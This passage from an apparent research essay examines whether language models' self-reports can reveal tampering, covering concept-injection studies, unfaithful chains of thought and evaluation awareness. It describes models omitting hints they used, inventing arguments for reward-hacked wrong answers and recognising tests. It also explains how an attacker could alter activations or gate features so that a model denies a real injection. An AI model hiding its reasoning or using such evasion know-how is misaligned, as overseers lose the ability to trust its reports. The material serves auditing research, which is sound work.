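A model's statements might fail to match its behaviour because the questionnaire and the task put it in different states, or because its statements and behaviour depend on different things inside it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) investigated this using steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, as concept injection does. They applied the same direction at the same strength while four small open models either filled in questionnaires about risk or played one of two games, the card game or one that involved pumping up a balloon that might burst. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than that of random directions.

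Directions derived from descriptions of personality, such as that of a person who seeks thrills, changed the self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions derived from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 combinations and hardly affected the self-reports. Only 7 percent of the effect carried over to the other game, so the direction did not represent a general appetite for risk.

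Directions built from instructions for a particular game, such as "flip as many cards as possible", seemed to move both. The researchers suspected that these directions partly represented surface features, such as a preference for large numbers. When they removed the components for such features, only 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained.

They then blended a direction B that moved behaviour with a direction S that moved self-reports:

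v = (1 − β)B + sβS

Here β sets how much of the blend comes from S, and s is either +1 or −1. The researchers rescaled each blend to a standard length. With s = +1, statements and behaviour moved together in 91 percent of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Some of these models took more risks while describing themselves as more cautious.

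Corruption that acted like B would make a model riskier but barely change its self-description. The riskier model and the original would then give the same report about equally often, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

Real corruption may not act like B. Steering pushes on one direction at a time, while fine-tuning changes many things at once, and in the emergently misaligned models described earlier, self-ratings changed along with behaviour. The experiment also covered only one trait, in models with about 7 or 8 billion weights that made single decisions. It shows that what a model says about itself can fail to match what it does, but not how often training causes that mismatch.

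### Reasons that models leave out

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This can look like a self-report, and an auditor might search it for a hidden influence instead of asking the model. In a test Anthropic published in April 2025, the researchers supplied the influence themselves by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Among the cases in which the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

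Some hints came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

A model's silence about a hint was weak evidence that it hadn't used the hint. Even if the models never claimed to have used a hint they hadn't, Claude's silence would multiply the odds that it had used one by 0.75, and R1's by 0.61.

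The researchers also rewarded models for picking wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they admitted it in under 2 percent of their chains of thought. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer. Silence in those settings would multiply the odds by no less than 0.98, so it is almost no evidence.

Rewarding Claude for correct answers on harder problems, where reasoning was more useful, at first made it more likely to admit using hints, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one test and 20 percent on another. Both models are now old, and the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing. Anthropic notes that it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasoning on a task it can't do without that reasoning.

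### Models that don't know which model they are

To answer some questions about corruption, such as whether it has changed, a model would need to know what it was like before. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, leaving out the developer's instructions that normally include the name. The models correctly identified their family, but not their tier (such as Haiku or Opus) or version.

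They also misjudged their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 is among the strongest public models and Claude Haiku 5.5 belongs to a smaller tier, but they gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of ability. When Variengien let models search the web and write code to test themselves, the models hardly revised their estimates. Most of the revisions came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. Variengien suspects that models' beliefs about themselves come more from training data about older models than from their own behaviour.

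Models are also poor at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to identify which of the ten had written a passage. They were right 10.3 percent of the time for short passages and 10.9 percent for longer ones, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Only four ever correctly named themselves. Nearly 98 percent of guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the passages, so the models seem to have been guessing famous names.

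A model's self-description can depend on formatting. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight small open models with and without the chat template, the markers that software puts around messages to show who is speaking. The models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" with the template, and more phrases such as "I feel" without it. An auditor who compares a suspect model with clean controls therefore has to use the same template for all of them, or the template could account for any difference between them.

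A model that doesn't know its version or its normal abilities has little to compare its present state with. This may help explain why the fine-tuned models that Yoshida and colleagues questioned did so badly when asked whether they had become safer or riskier. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by asking about present behaviour instead, such as whether the model ever labels harmful messages as safe. The model can answer that without remembering an earlier version of itself, though it still has to know what it does.

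### How a developer uses a model's answers

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about and that would affect their behaviour across most situations. It supports this with four narrower claims about its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the processes that trained the current models, and the results of an alignment assessment. None of the four, as worded, appeals to the model's own account of its aims.

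Anthropic asked a model to review the report, and included the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal documents, Slack channels and code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and the model began it by stating that, as a Claude model, it had a conflict of interest.

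Here the model was commenting on a document rather than on its own aims. Anthropic's staff can check any omission it points to against the records. But a misaligned model could include the statement about a conflict of interest as easily as an aligned one, so the statement is weak evidence of whether the model that wrote the review is aligned.

Three researchers at METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They could judge Anthropic's reasoning, but they did not gather new evidence about the models. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither.

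A model may also answer differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. They found such signs and linked them to a substantive choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An auditor who asks such a model about its aims has the same difficulty, because a direct question about hidden aims is easy to recognise as a test.

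## Can a model notice that its internal activity has been altered?

A self-report is hard to check when nobody knows the internal state it is supposed to describe. In concept injection, the researcher creates that state and can check the report against it. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can use the same method to tamper with it.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey first found a pattern of activations for each of 50 words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "algorithms". He gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words and subtracted their average. If h(w) is the list of numbers recorded for word w, the concept vector v(w) is:

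v(w) = h(w) − average of h over the 100 other words

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to the word. Lindsey then added a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model was working on a different text:

new h = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at strengths of 2 and 4, at a layer about two thirds of the way through.

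The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to detect an injection and name the right concept. The claim had to come before any mention of the concept, because an injected vector affects which words a model produces, and the model could infer the injection from an odd word in its own reply. One trial counted as a failure because the model denied detecting anything, began to describe its "typical amphitheaters" state of mind, remarked that this was odd and only then changed its answer to yes.

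Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. When the injection was weak, they usually said there was none. With "ocean" injected, one reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, they talked about the concept instead of answering the question. With "vegetables" injected, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

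Two simpler explanations do not fit the results well. The vectors might just push the model towards answering yes, so Lindsey repeated the injections with 20 questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also have reported an injection only because that let it talk about the concept, so he changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18 percent.

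### What the answer is worth

In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. The actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of making no false claims in 100 trials (0.97^100 is about 0.05).

An admission therefore multiplies the odds of an injection by at least 20/3, or about 7. A denial multiplies them by about 0.8, because 80 percent of altered runs and nearly all unaltered runs produce one. If the prior probability of an injection were 10 percent, an admission would raise it to at least 43 percent and a denial would lower it to about 8 percent.

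The 20 percent figure includes only replies that named the right concept. An auditor who had not made the injection couldn't check the name and would have to count every "yes". That could only raise the detection rate, so the factor of 7 is a minimum.

However, this holds only for a model that knows what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent of trials without one. A yes multiplies the odds that there was an injection by only 2.1, and a no multiplies them by 0.73. Only 2 of the 50 replies to injections seemed to reflect the injected concept. An auditor who suspects tampering but doesn't know what kind may be closer to this case.

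Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, did best. Newer models may do better, although among the other Claude models the results did not closely follow capability.

### Words the model did not choose

A model might also notice tampering by comparing the text in its context with what it had been about to write. When Lindsey planted a word in the replies of the models he tested, they usually said they had not meant to write it. They could have reread the conversation and worked out what they would have written, or used the activations from before the word appeared, which already contained a prediction of the answer.

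To find out which, he altered only those earlier activations. He injected the concept of the planted word while the model processed the sentence that had supposedly prompted it, then asked the model whether it had meant the word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, this made the model less likely to deny having meant the word. Injecting the concept of a different word did not have this effect, nor did injecting the right concept after the planted word had appeared. The model was therefore relying at least partly on its record of what it had been about to say.

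For Opus 4.1, this worked best at a layer just past halfway through the model. The best layer for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. The two kinds of self-check seem to use different mechanisms, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

The model sometimes accepted the word only half-heartedly. In the "bread" example, it backed away from its invented reason as too strange. Lindsey still counted this as acceptance because the model had not called the word an accident.

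The experiment shows how tampering can defeat a model's own check. The model compares the words in its context with a record in its activations, and it has no independent copy of that record. It may notice a mismatch if an attacker changes only the words, but an attacker who also changes the record to match can make the model accept words it never chose as its own. Asking the model again would not help, because it would use the same altered record.

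### A signal that fades before the answer

Only Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations. Anyone can run them on open models, but the results have been mixed. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year's worth of injection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller called the overall picture "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection.

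Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can contain a signal that its answer doesn't reveal. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. When a model processes a conversation, the software stores some of the results for each token in a KV cache, so that later tokens can use them without recomputing them. The researchers injected a concept into the middle third of the layers while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message.

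The model wrote nothing during the injection, and the injection ended before the question arrived, so the model could detect it only from the stored results.

The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" instead of collecting replies. The probability was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. An auditor would hear "no" almost every time either way, so the answer would be nearly worthless as evidence.

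The researchers learned more from the inner layers. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, turning activations into word probabilities, to the activations at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. The effect of an injection appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

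These layers also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and read its choice at layer 62. With the most favourable prompt, the choice was right 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this may show only that the injected pattern persisted, not that the model recognised it as an injection. Still, an auditor with access to the inner layers could learn something that isn't in the model's final answer, which is the idea behind using probes.

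### How much the prompt matters

Changing the prompt made the model's answers reflect part of this signal. The researchers added a document that explained how a language model can draw on its own earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of a "yes" then rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. A "yes" therefore multiplied the odds of an injection by about 50, and a "no" multiplied them by 0.61.

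Other results complicate the idea that the model needed accurate information about itself. The researchers tried 24 prompts and scored each by averaging the model's accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50 percent. The accurate description of the experiment scored 50 percent alone and 70 percent with the document. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", with meaningless filler text, scored 84 percent.

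When the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, the score with the document was again 84 percent. The model was agreeing that they had fine-tuned it when they had not, which fits the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) that models detect only that something is unusual.

The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. With the accurate description, its score fell from 75.2 percent without the document to 37.9 percent with it. A score below 50 means the model said yes more often when there was no injection than when there was one, so a yes would have been evidence against an injection. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 55 to 88.6 percent with the document.

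Injections also shifted answers to some unrelated questions towards "yes", by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift for questions about injection was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the answers to unrelated questions shifted more than the answers about injection. Some of the apparent detection may therefore come from a general effect on answers the model was unsure of.

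A prompt that works on one model may not work on another. But an auditor with access to the weights can inject concepts into the suspect model, using the prompt planned for the audit, and measure both rates directly.

### The circuit behind the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, produces its answer. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and used a tool called a transcoder to break down the computation in the later layers into features that each respond to a particular kind of pattern. They found that two groups of features mattered for the answer.

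"Evidence carriers" are most common just after the injection layer. Each responds to injections in particular directions. For example, one that normally responds to geological terms becomes active when the researchers inject "granite". There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group is essential.

"Gate" features appear later, in layers 45 to 61, and push the model towards answering no. They are most active when there is no injection, and many of them normally respond to text that leads into a negative answer. When an injection activates the evidence carriers, the carriers suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model reports an injection instead of giving its default "no".

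The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. They left the injected concept in place but reset the gates to their usual activity, and the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they instead gave the gates the activity they would have during an injection, without injecting anything, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Switching off the evidence carriers during an injection roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

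An attacker with the same access could in principle use these methods to make a model deny a real injection or report one that never happened, without changing what the model knows about the concept. With the gates reset, the model still named the injected concept correctly 46.2 percent of the time when the researchers started its reply with an admission, compared with 57.7 percent before the reset. This shows that noticing an injection and naming it rely on largely separate parts of the network. Starting the reply with an admission would not help an auditor decide whether an injection had occurred, since a clean model forced to begin the same way would also have to name something.

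The circuit also makes it less likely that injections merely push the model along a single direction that leads to "yes". If they did, subtracting concept B from concept A might trigger a report, but subtracting A from B should not, because it would push the model the opposite way. Both subtractions triggered reports for 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed.

Gemma noticed some concepts much more often than others. It detected "trees" 97 percent of the time and "monuments" never. Macar and colleagues divided the 500 concepts into 242 that the model detected fairly often (66.1 percent of the time on average) and 258 that it seldom detected (8.8 percent). Repeating the question therefore adds less evidence than the overall average of about 37 percent suggests. If every concept had that detection rate, ten denials in a row would multiply the odds of an injection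 by about 0.01. With the separate rates for the two groups, they would multiply the odds by at least 0.2.

Gemma was less sensitive to wording than Qwen-32B. It still detected injections, with no false positives, when the prompt understated how common they were and included an instruction to be cautious. But requiring a fixed reply format, "Detection: Yes/No", suppressed its reports, and asking it to write a story about an AI describing its internal state led to made-up reports. An auditor who requires a fixed format to make answers easy to count could therefore miss some true admissions.

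### What training adds and what it suppresses

After pretraining alone, Gemma could not tell altered runs from unaltered ones, and it claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time in both cases. The gates' pattern of strong activity without an injection and weak activity with one was also much fainter at that stage.

To find out when in training the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers have published versions from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model made many false reports and was more likely to report an injection when there was none than when there was one. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. False reports fell to about zero, and the detection rate was about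 10 percentage points higher.

The researchers then repeated the last step themselves, starting from the fine-tuned version and using 5,000 pairs of answers. Ordinary DPO produced a detection rate 14.4 points above the false positive rate. Training on the preferred answers alone left it 13.5 points below, and DPO with the preferences reversed left it 21.8 points below. Pairs from any single domain produced some ability to detect changes, so the subject of the answers hardly mattered. The ability came from the comparison between a better and a worse answer, but the researchers did not find out why.

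Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, also seems to suppress true reports. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research traced much of this behaviour to a single direction in the activations. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. They removed the refusal direction from Gemma and repeated the experiment at a lower injection strength, because stronger injections made the modified model incoherent. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

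| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none | An admission multiplies the odds by | A denial multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | About 40% | 42.3% | About 1 | About 1 |
| Ordinary chat model | 10.8% | 0% | No finite estimate | 0.89 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 0.39 |

Removing the refusal direction made a denial much more informative. It may also have made an admission less informative, since the ordinary model gave no false reports. An auditor might therefore question both versions, giving more weight to the ordinary model's admissions and the modified model's denials. But the modification also removes a safeguard against harmful requests, so it is suitable for a test copy but not for a model in use.

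A much smaller intervention worked even better. The researchers added a single vector to the output of one layer on every run, and trained it on 400 concepts with the correct answers about whether an injection had taken place. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false positives. It rose even for injections at layers later than the one with the added vector. This suggests that the vector mostly made the model more likely to report what it already detected, rather than giving it a new ability.

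These results support one explanation that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues propose for why the signal fades in Qwen's last layers, which is that training after pretraining discourages models from claiming unusual abilities. However, no one has shown that the same features are responsible in both models. Macar and colleagues also warn that methods for getting models to report injections more often could make false reports more convincing. They recommend treating these reports in safety-critical settings as an additional signal, not as authoritative.

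### Injections that no one tried to hide

The researchers injected patterns for ordinary words and looked for the layers and strengths at which the models would detect them. An attacker would instead look for layers and strengths that have the desired effect on behaviour without being detected. The reply about the calm ocean shows that an injection can influence what a model writes even as the model denies it.

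A model may find it harder to notice patterns that don't correspond to a word. When Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, he had to make them stronger than the concept vectors before the model noticed any. Even then, it noticed only 9 in 100, and the words it claimed to detect had no apparent connection to the vectors.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a particular word, that the model can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report its other internal representations. Lindsey's concept injections started from words, so they may favour changes that a model can report, whereas an attacker has no reason to choose such changes.

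Developers may also want to alter a model without it noticing. For example, one proposal is to steer a model's activations during a safety test so that it doesn't recognise the test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues caution developers against assuming that such steering goes unnoticed. Qwen's consistent "no" would not have been good evidence that the steering had gone unnoticed.

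## Is the model detecting the alteration or just something unusual?

If a model reports injections more often when they are present, it is responding to something, but it hasn't necessarily detected the injection. An injection can make a model more likely to say yes to any question, or put it in a state that other causes could also produce.

### A push towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for a general push towards "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They injected a concept while the model processed a short sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They did not collect answers. They recorded d, the score the network gave "YES" minus the score it gave "NO". At a temperature of 1, and counting only those two words, the chance of a yes is:

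P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Without an injection, d was −3.96, which corresponds to a 2 percent chance of a yes. The strongest injection at the first layer raised d by 3.19 on average, which brought the chance to about 32 percent. This increase does not by itself show detection, because the same injection raised d by 3.22 when the question was a factual one whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and their average difference was close to zero.

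A yes from this model would still be evidence of an injection, because 32 percent is much more than 2 percent, but an auditor could learn about as much by asking the model about breathing underwater.

The original experiments on Claude included a similar check, in which injections did not make the model answer yes to such questions more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online article about open models, objects that counting answers can miss a shift in the scores. Suppose an injection adds 3 to d whatever the question. If d starts at −3, the chance of a yes rises from 5 to 50 percent. If d starts at −8, as it might when the answer is obvious, the chance rises only from 0.03 to 0.7 percent, and a check with 20 questions would probably miss the shift.

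The article compares how far injections shifted answers in 14 open models. On average, answers to the question about injected thoughts shifted no further than answers to the factual questions, but the models differed widely. In the smallest Qwen model tested, the answer about injections shifted 4.14 further than the factual answers, while in Qwen-32B it shifted 2.83 less. The article also suggests that injections push models towards indifference between "yes" and "no" rather than towards "yes". Several models moved towards "no" on questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round, and answers that started out more certain generally moved more.

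Macar and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. They found that opposite injections could both make Gemma report an injection, which is evidence against a single "yes" direction. Any strong disturbance might still make the model indifferent between "yes" and "no". But a model that had only lost its confidence in "no" should say "yes" about half the time, and Gemma reported the "trees" injection almost every time.

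Two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, also provide counterevidence. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which these models had answered no, and used the logit lens to read the odds of "yes" at each layer. In the middle layers, injections often raised those odds to between 10 and 1,000 times their usual level. On simple factual questions, injections lowered the odds. A general push toward "yes" doesn't account for these results, though it seems to account for everything in Llama 8B's yes-or-no answers.

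### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. An injection that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would not help it choose the right sentence. They repeated the test with the injection in each of the ten positions, so a bias towards a particular number or sentence could not raise the score either. With the best choice of layer and injection strength, the model was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

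In another test, the researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. For strengths of 3 and 7, the model answered correctly 83 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

So the model had usable information about the location and strength of injections, even though its yes-or-no answers revealed nothing specific about them. This held only for injections in the early layers, and an attacker can choose the layer. The model could no longer find the altered sentence when the injection was beyond about layer 8, and its comparisons of strength were no better than chance for injections from layer 15 onwards.

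The question also presupposes an injection. A clean model would name a sentence too, so an auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether anyone has tampered with the model. The auditor could shuffle the sentences a few times and see whether the model keeps choosing the same one, but would first have to measure how often clean models do that. If the tampering affected the whole conversation equally, no sentence would stand out.

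### Noticing something and guessing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into their two large models. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. Llama reported one in 4 to 32 percent and named it in 1 to 13 percent. Neither model made a false report in its control runs, but Qwen had only 30 of them and Llama 50. Qwen's false positive rate could therefore be almost 10 percent, so a report at its best layer multiplies the odds of an injection by at least 5 or 6.

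Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 75 percent of those cases it said "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had a partial view of the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. When asked to name a word with no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent. Llama also said "apple" more than any other wrong word, though in only 21 percent of cases.

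The researchers then gave the models a hint by replacing "Ok," the model's usual reply to the instructions in the prompt, with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." The hint helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6 to 24 percent, while its detection rate rose by no more than about 11 percentage points at any layer. Noticing an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to be separate processes, as Macar and colleagues also found in Gemma.

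A model may name the injected concept correctly without having recognised it, because an injection that continues during the reply makes the model more likely to write the concept's name. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen named far fewer concepts correctly. *Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar result from yes-or-no questions. Models asked whether they had detected a thought about oceans moved as far towards "yes" when the injected concept was a very different one, such as masquerades, as when it was oceans. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

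Even a "yes" from the model depends on how the question is framed. At many layers, Qwen under injection was as likely to say that the researchers had injected another model as that they had injected Qwen. At one setting where it did distinguish the two, it still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 percent. It reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of those answers, so these controls account for only part of its detection rate.

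*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another attempt with the same Llama model, found no effect when it counted only replies that both reported an injection and named the concept. An auditor should treat the report and the name as separate pieces of evidence.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that even a reliable report of an injection would not show that a model introspects. One of their two conditions for introspection is privileged access, by which they mean that the report must depend on internal states that no one could work out from the input alone.

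This condition is easy to miss. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, then showed the model examples of sentences with their group labels. The model learned to label new sentences correctly, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations. Singh and colleagues later found that simple classifiers trained only on the input, before any layer had processed it, did at least as well as the model. In another version of the task, they scrambled the data so that the groups were unrelated to the sentences' meanings. The groups still corresponded to a direction in the activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always picking the more common label.

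Concept injection meets this condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. The other condition is second-order computation. The model must form a representation about one of its other representations, such as "my normal processing has changed", and its report must come from that representation. Using internal states is not enough, since a model also relies on its activations to label a film review as positive, which isn't usually called introspection.

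Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm (overall size) of the activations passes a threshold. This rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything as an internal state. To distinguish it from a real monitor, a researcher would need cases where the two should give different results, such as an injection that leaves the norm unchanged or a text that raises it without any injection.

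The difference matters to an auditor because an attacker who knew about the threshold could stay below it, and the rates measured on ordinary injections would then be far too optimistic.

### A prompt that passes for an injection

In the original experiments, every trial either had an injection or was normal, so a model that reports injections and a model that reports anything unusual would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial, called "gaslight". They left the activations alone but put a line before the question telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

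They first gave the models only the two original answers, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well on the original trials and made very few false reports when there was neither an injection nor an odd prompt. By this measure, Llama was much better at introspection than Claude had been. But both models also often reported injections in the gaslight trials.

This may seem unfair because the models had no way to report that the oddity was in the prompt, so the researchers offered three answers: a manipulated text, a manipulated "thought" or neither. Llama performed close to chance and tended to choose the manipulated thought. Qwen usually chose "neither" and could not distinguish the two manipulations. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result when given two answers but failed when given three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, even when given two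 answers.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports fit a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not conclude that the models can't introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two manipulations apart. Telling them apart would not show that a model monitors itself, because it could be recognising the typical signature of an injection. A model that does monitor itself might also fail the test because it doesn't know where a strange state came from.

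It may also be too broad to say that anything unusual sets off the report. Replacing "Ok." with "Bread." is unusual, but it caused no false reports in Lederman and Mahowald's models. The gaslight prompt is not only strange but also pulls the model towards a concept, as an injection does. Perhaps the models respond to that pull, whatever its source, but the two experiments used different models and no one has tested this directly.

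### What remains of the claim

Even after these controls, one can still claim that some models, with some prompts, report an injection more often when there is one than when the run is normal. This narrower claim could be called intervention reporting. Macar and colleagues require little more than this, since they count a model as showing introspective awareness only if its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate. Intervention reporting does not imply that the model represents its own states or that only injections cause the reports.

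The disagreement is partly about what counts as "introspection". Lederman and Mahowald still apply the word to their models. They compare the models to people, who often make up explanations of their own behaviour, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. On this view, a model can detect that something is off and still invent an explanation of what it is.

Shiller is more sceptical. In his December 2026 review, he reran the injection experiments and examined how accurate reports relate to models' tendency to deny having any mental states. He concluded that complicating factors "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection", but said that definitive conclusions are still out of reach. He thinks researchers at the leading companies now need to show that their own models, which outsiders can't test in this way, are different.

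That seems a fair demand of a claim about introspection. A reliable false positive rate is more useful to an auditor, though, and the experiments with gaslight prompts show how much that rate depends on what counts as a clean run.

### What a general alarm is worth

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model reports an injection in 40 percent of altered runs, 1 percent of clean runs with ordinary prompts and 30 percent of clean runs with prompts that pull it towards a concept. If q is the share of clean runs with such odd prompts, the false positive rate is:

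f = (1 − q) × 1% + q × 30%

The table shows what an admission is then worth if 10 percent of runs are altered.

| Clean runs with odd prompts | False positive rate | An admission multiplies the odds by | Probability of an injection after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40 | 82% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 10 | 53% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 2.6 | 22% |
| All | 30% | 1.3 | 13% |

The model and its detection rate are the same in every row. A researcher who tested only ordinary prompts would publish the first row, while an auditor whose users often write role-play instructions might be closer to the third. A denial also becomes weaker evidence, though the change is smaller. It multiplies the odds by 0.61 in the first row and by 0.86 in the last.

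Whether a report is false also depends on what the auditor is looking for. If an attacker adds a line about an obsession to the developer's instructions, the model is corrupted even though no one has touched its activations. If the model then reports "I detect an injected thought", it is wrong about the method but right that someone has interfered. An auditor checking for tampered hardware would count the report as a false alarm, but one checking the whole system would count it as a success.

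With an alarm that responds to several kinds of interference, the auditor doesn't have to guess the kind in advance. But the auditor still has to find out what happened, and anyone who can write a prompt can set the alarm off. In a service with 10,000 conversations a day, of which 10 have altered activations, ordinary prompts would produce 4 true alarms and about 100 false ones at the rates above. An attacker who sent another 1,000 odd prompts would add about 300 false alarms, making the 4 true ones much harder to find.

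The auditor can defend against this by first reading the text, where a strange prompt would be visible but an injection would not. The auditor then runs the same text through the same weights on trusted hardware. If the model reports an injection there too, the prompt is the likely cause. But an auditor who can do this can also compare the activations from the two runs directly, and no longer needs the model's report. The alarm is mainly useful for choosing which conversations to rerun. Without the attacker's prompts, it would cut reruns from 10,000 a day to about 104, but miss 6 of the 10 altered conversations.

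## Can a model tell that training gave it a backdoor?

A backdoor usually does nothing until its trigger appears, so a model that reports one has to rely on some other trace that training left.

### Describing a behaviour that the training data never named

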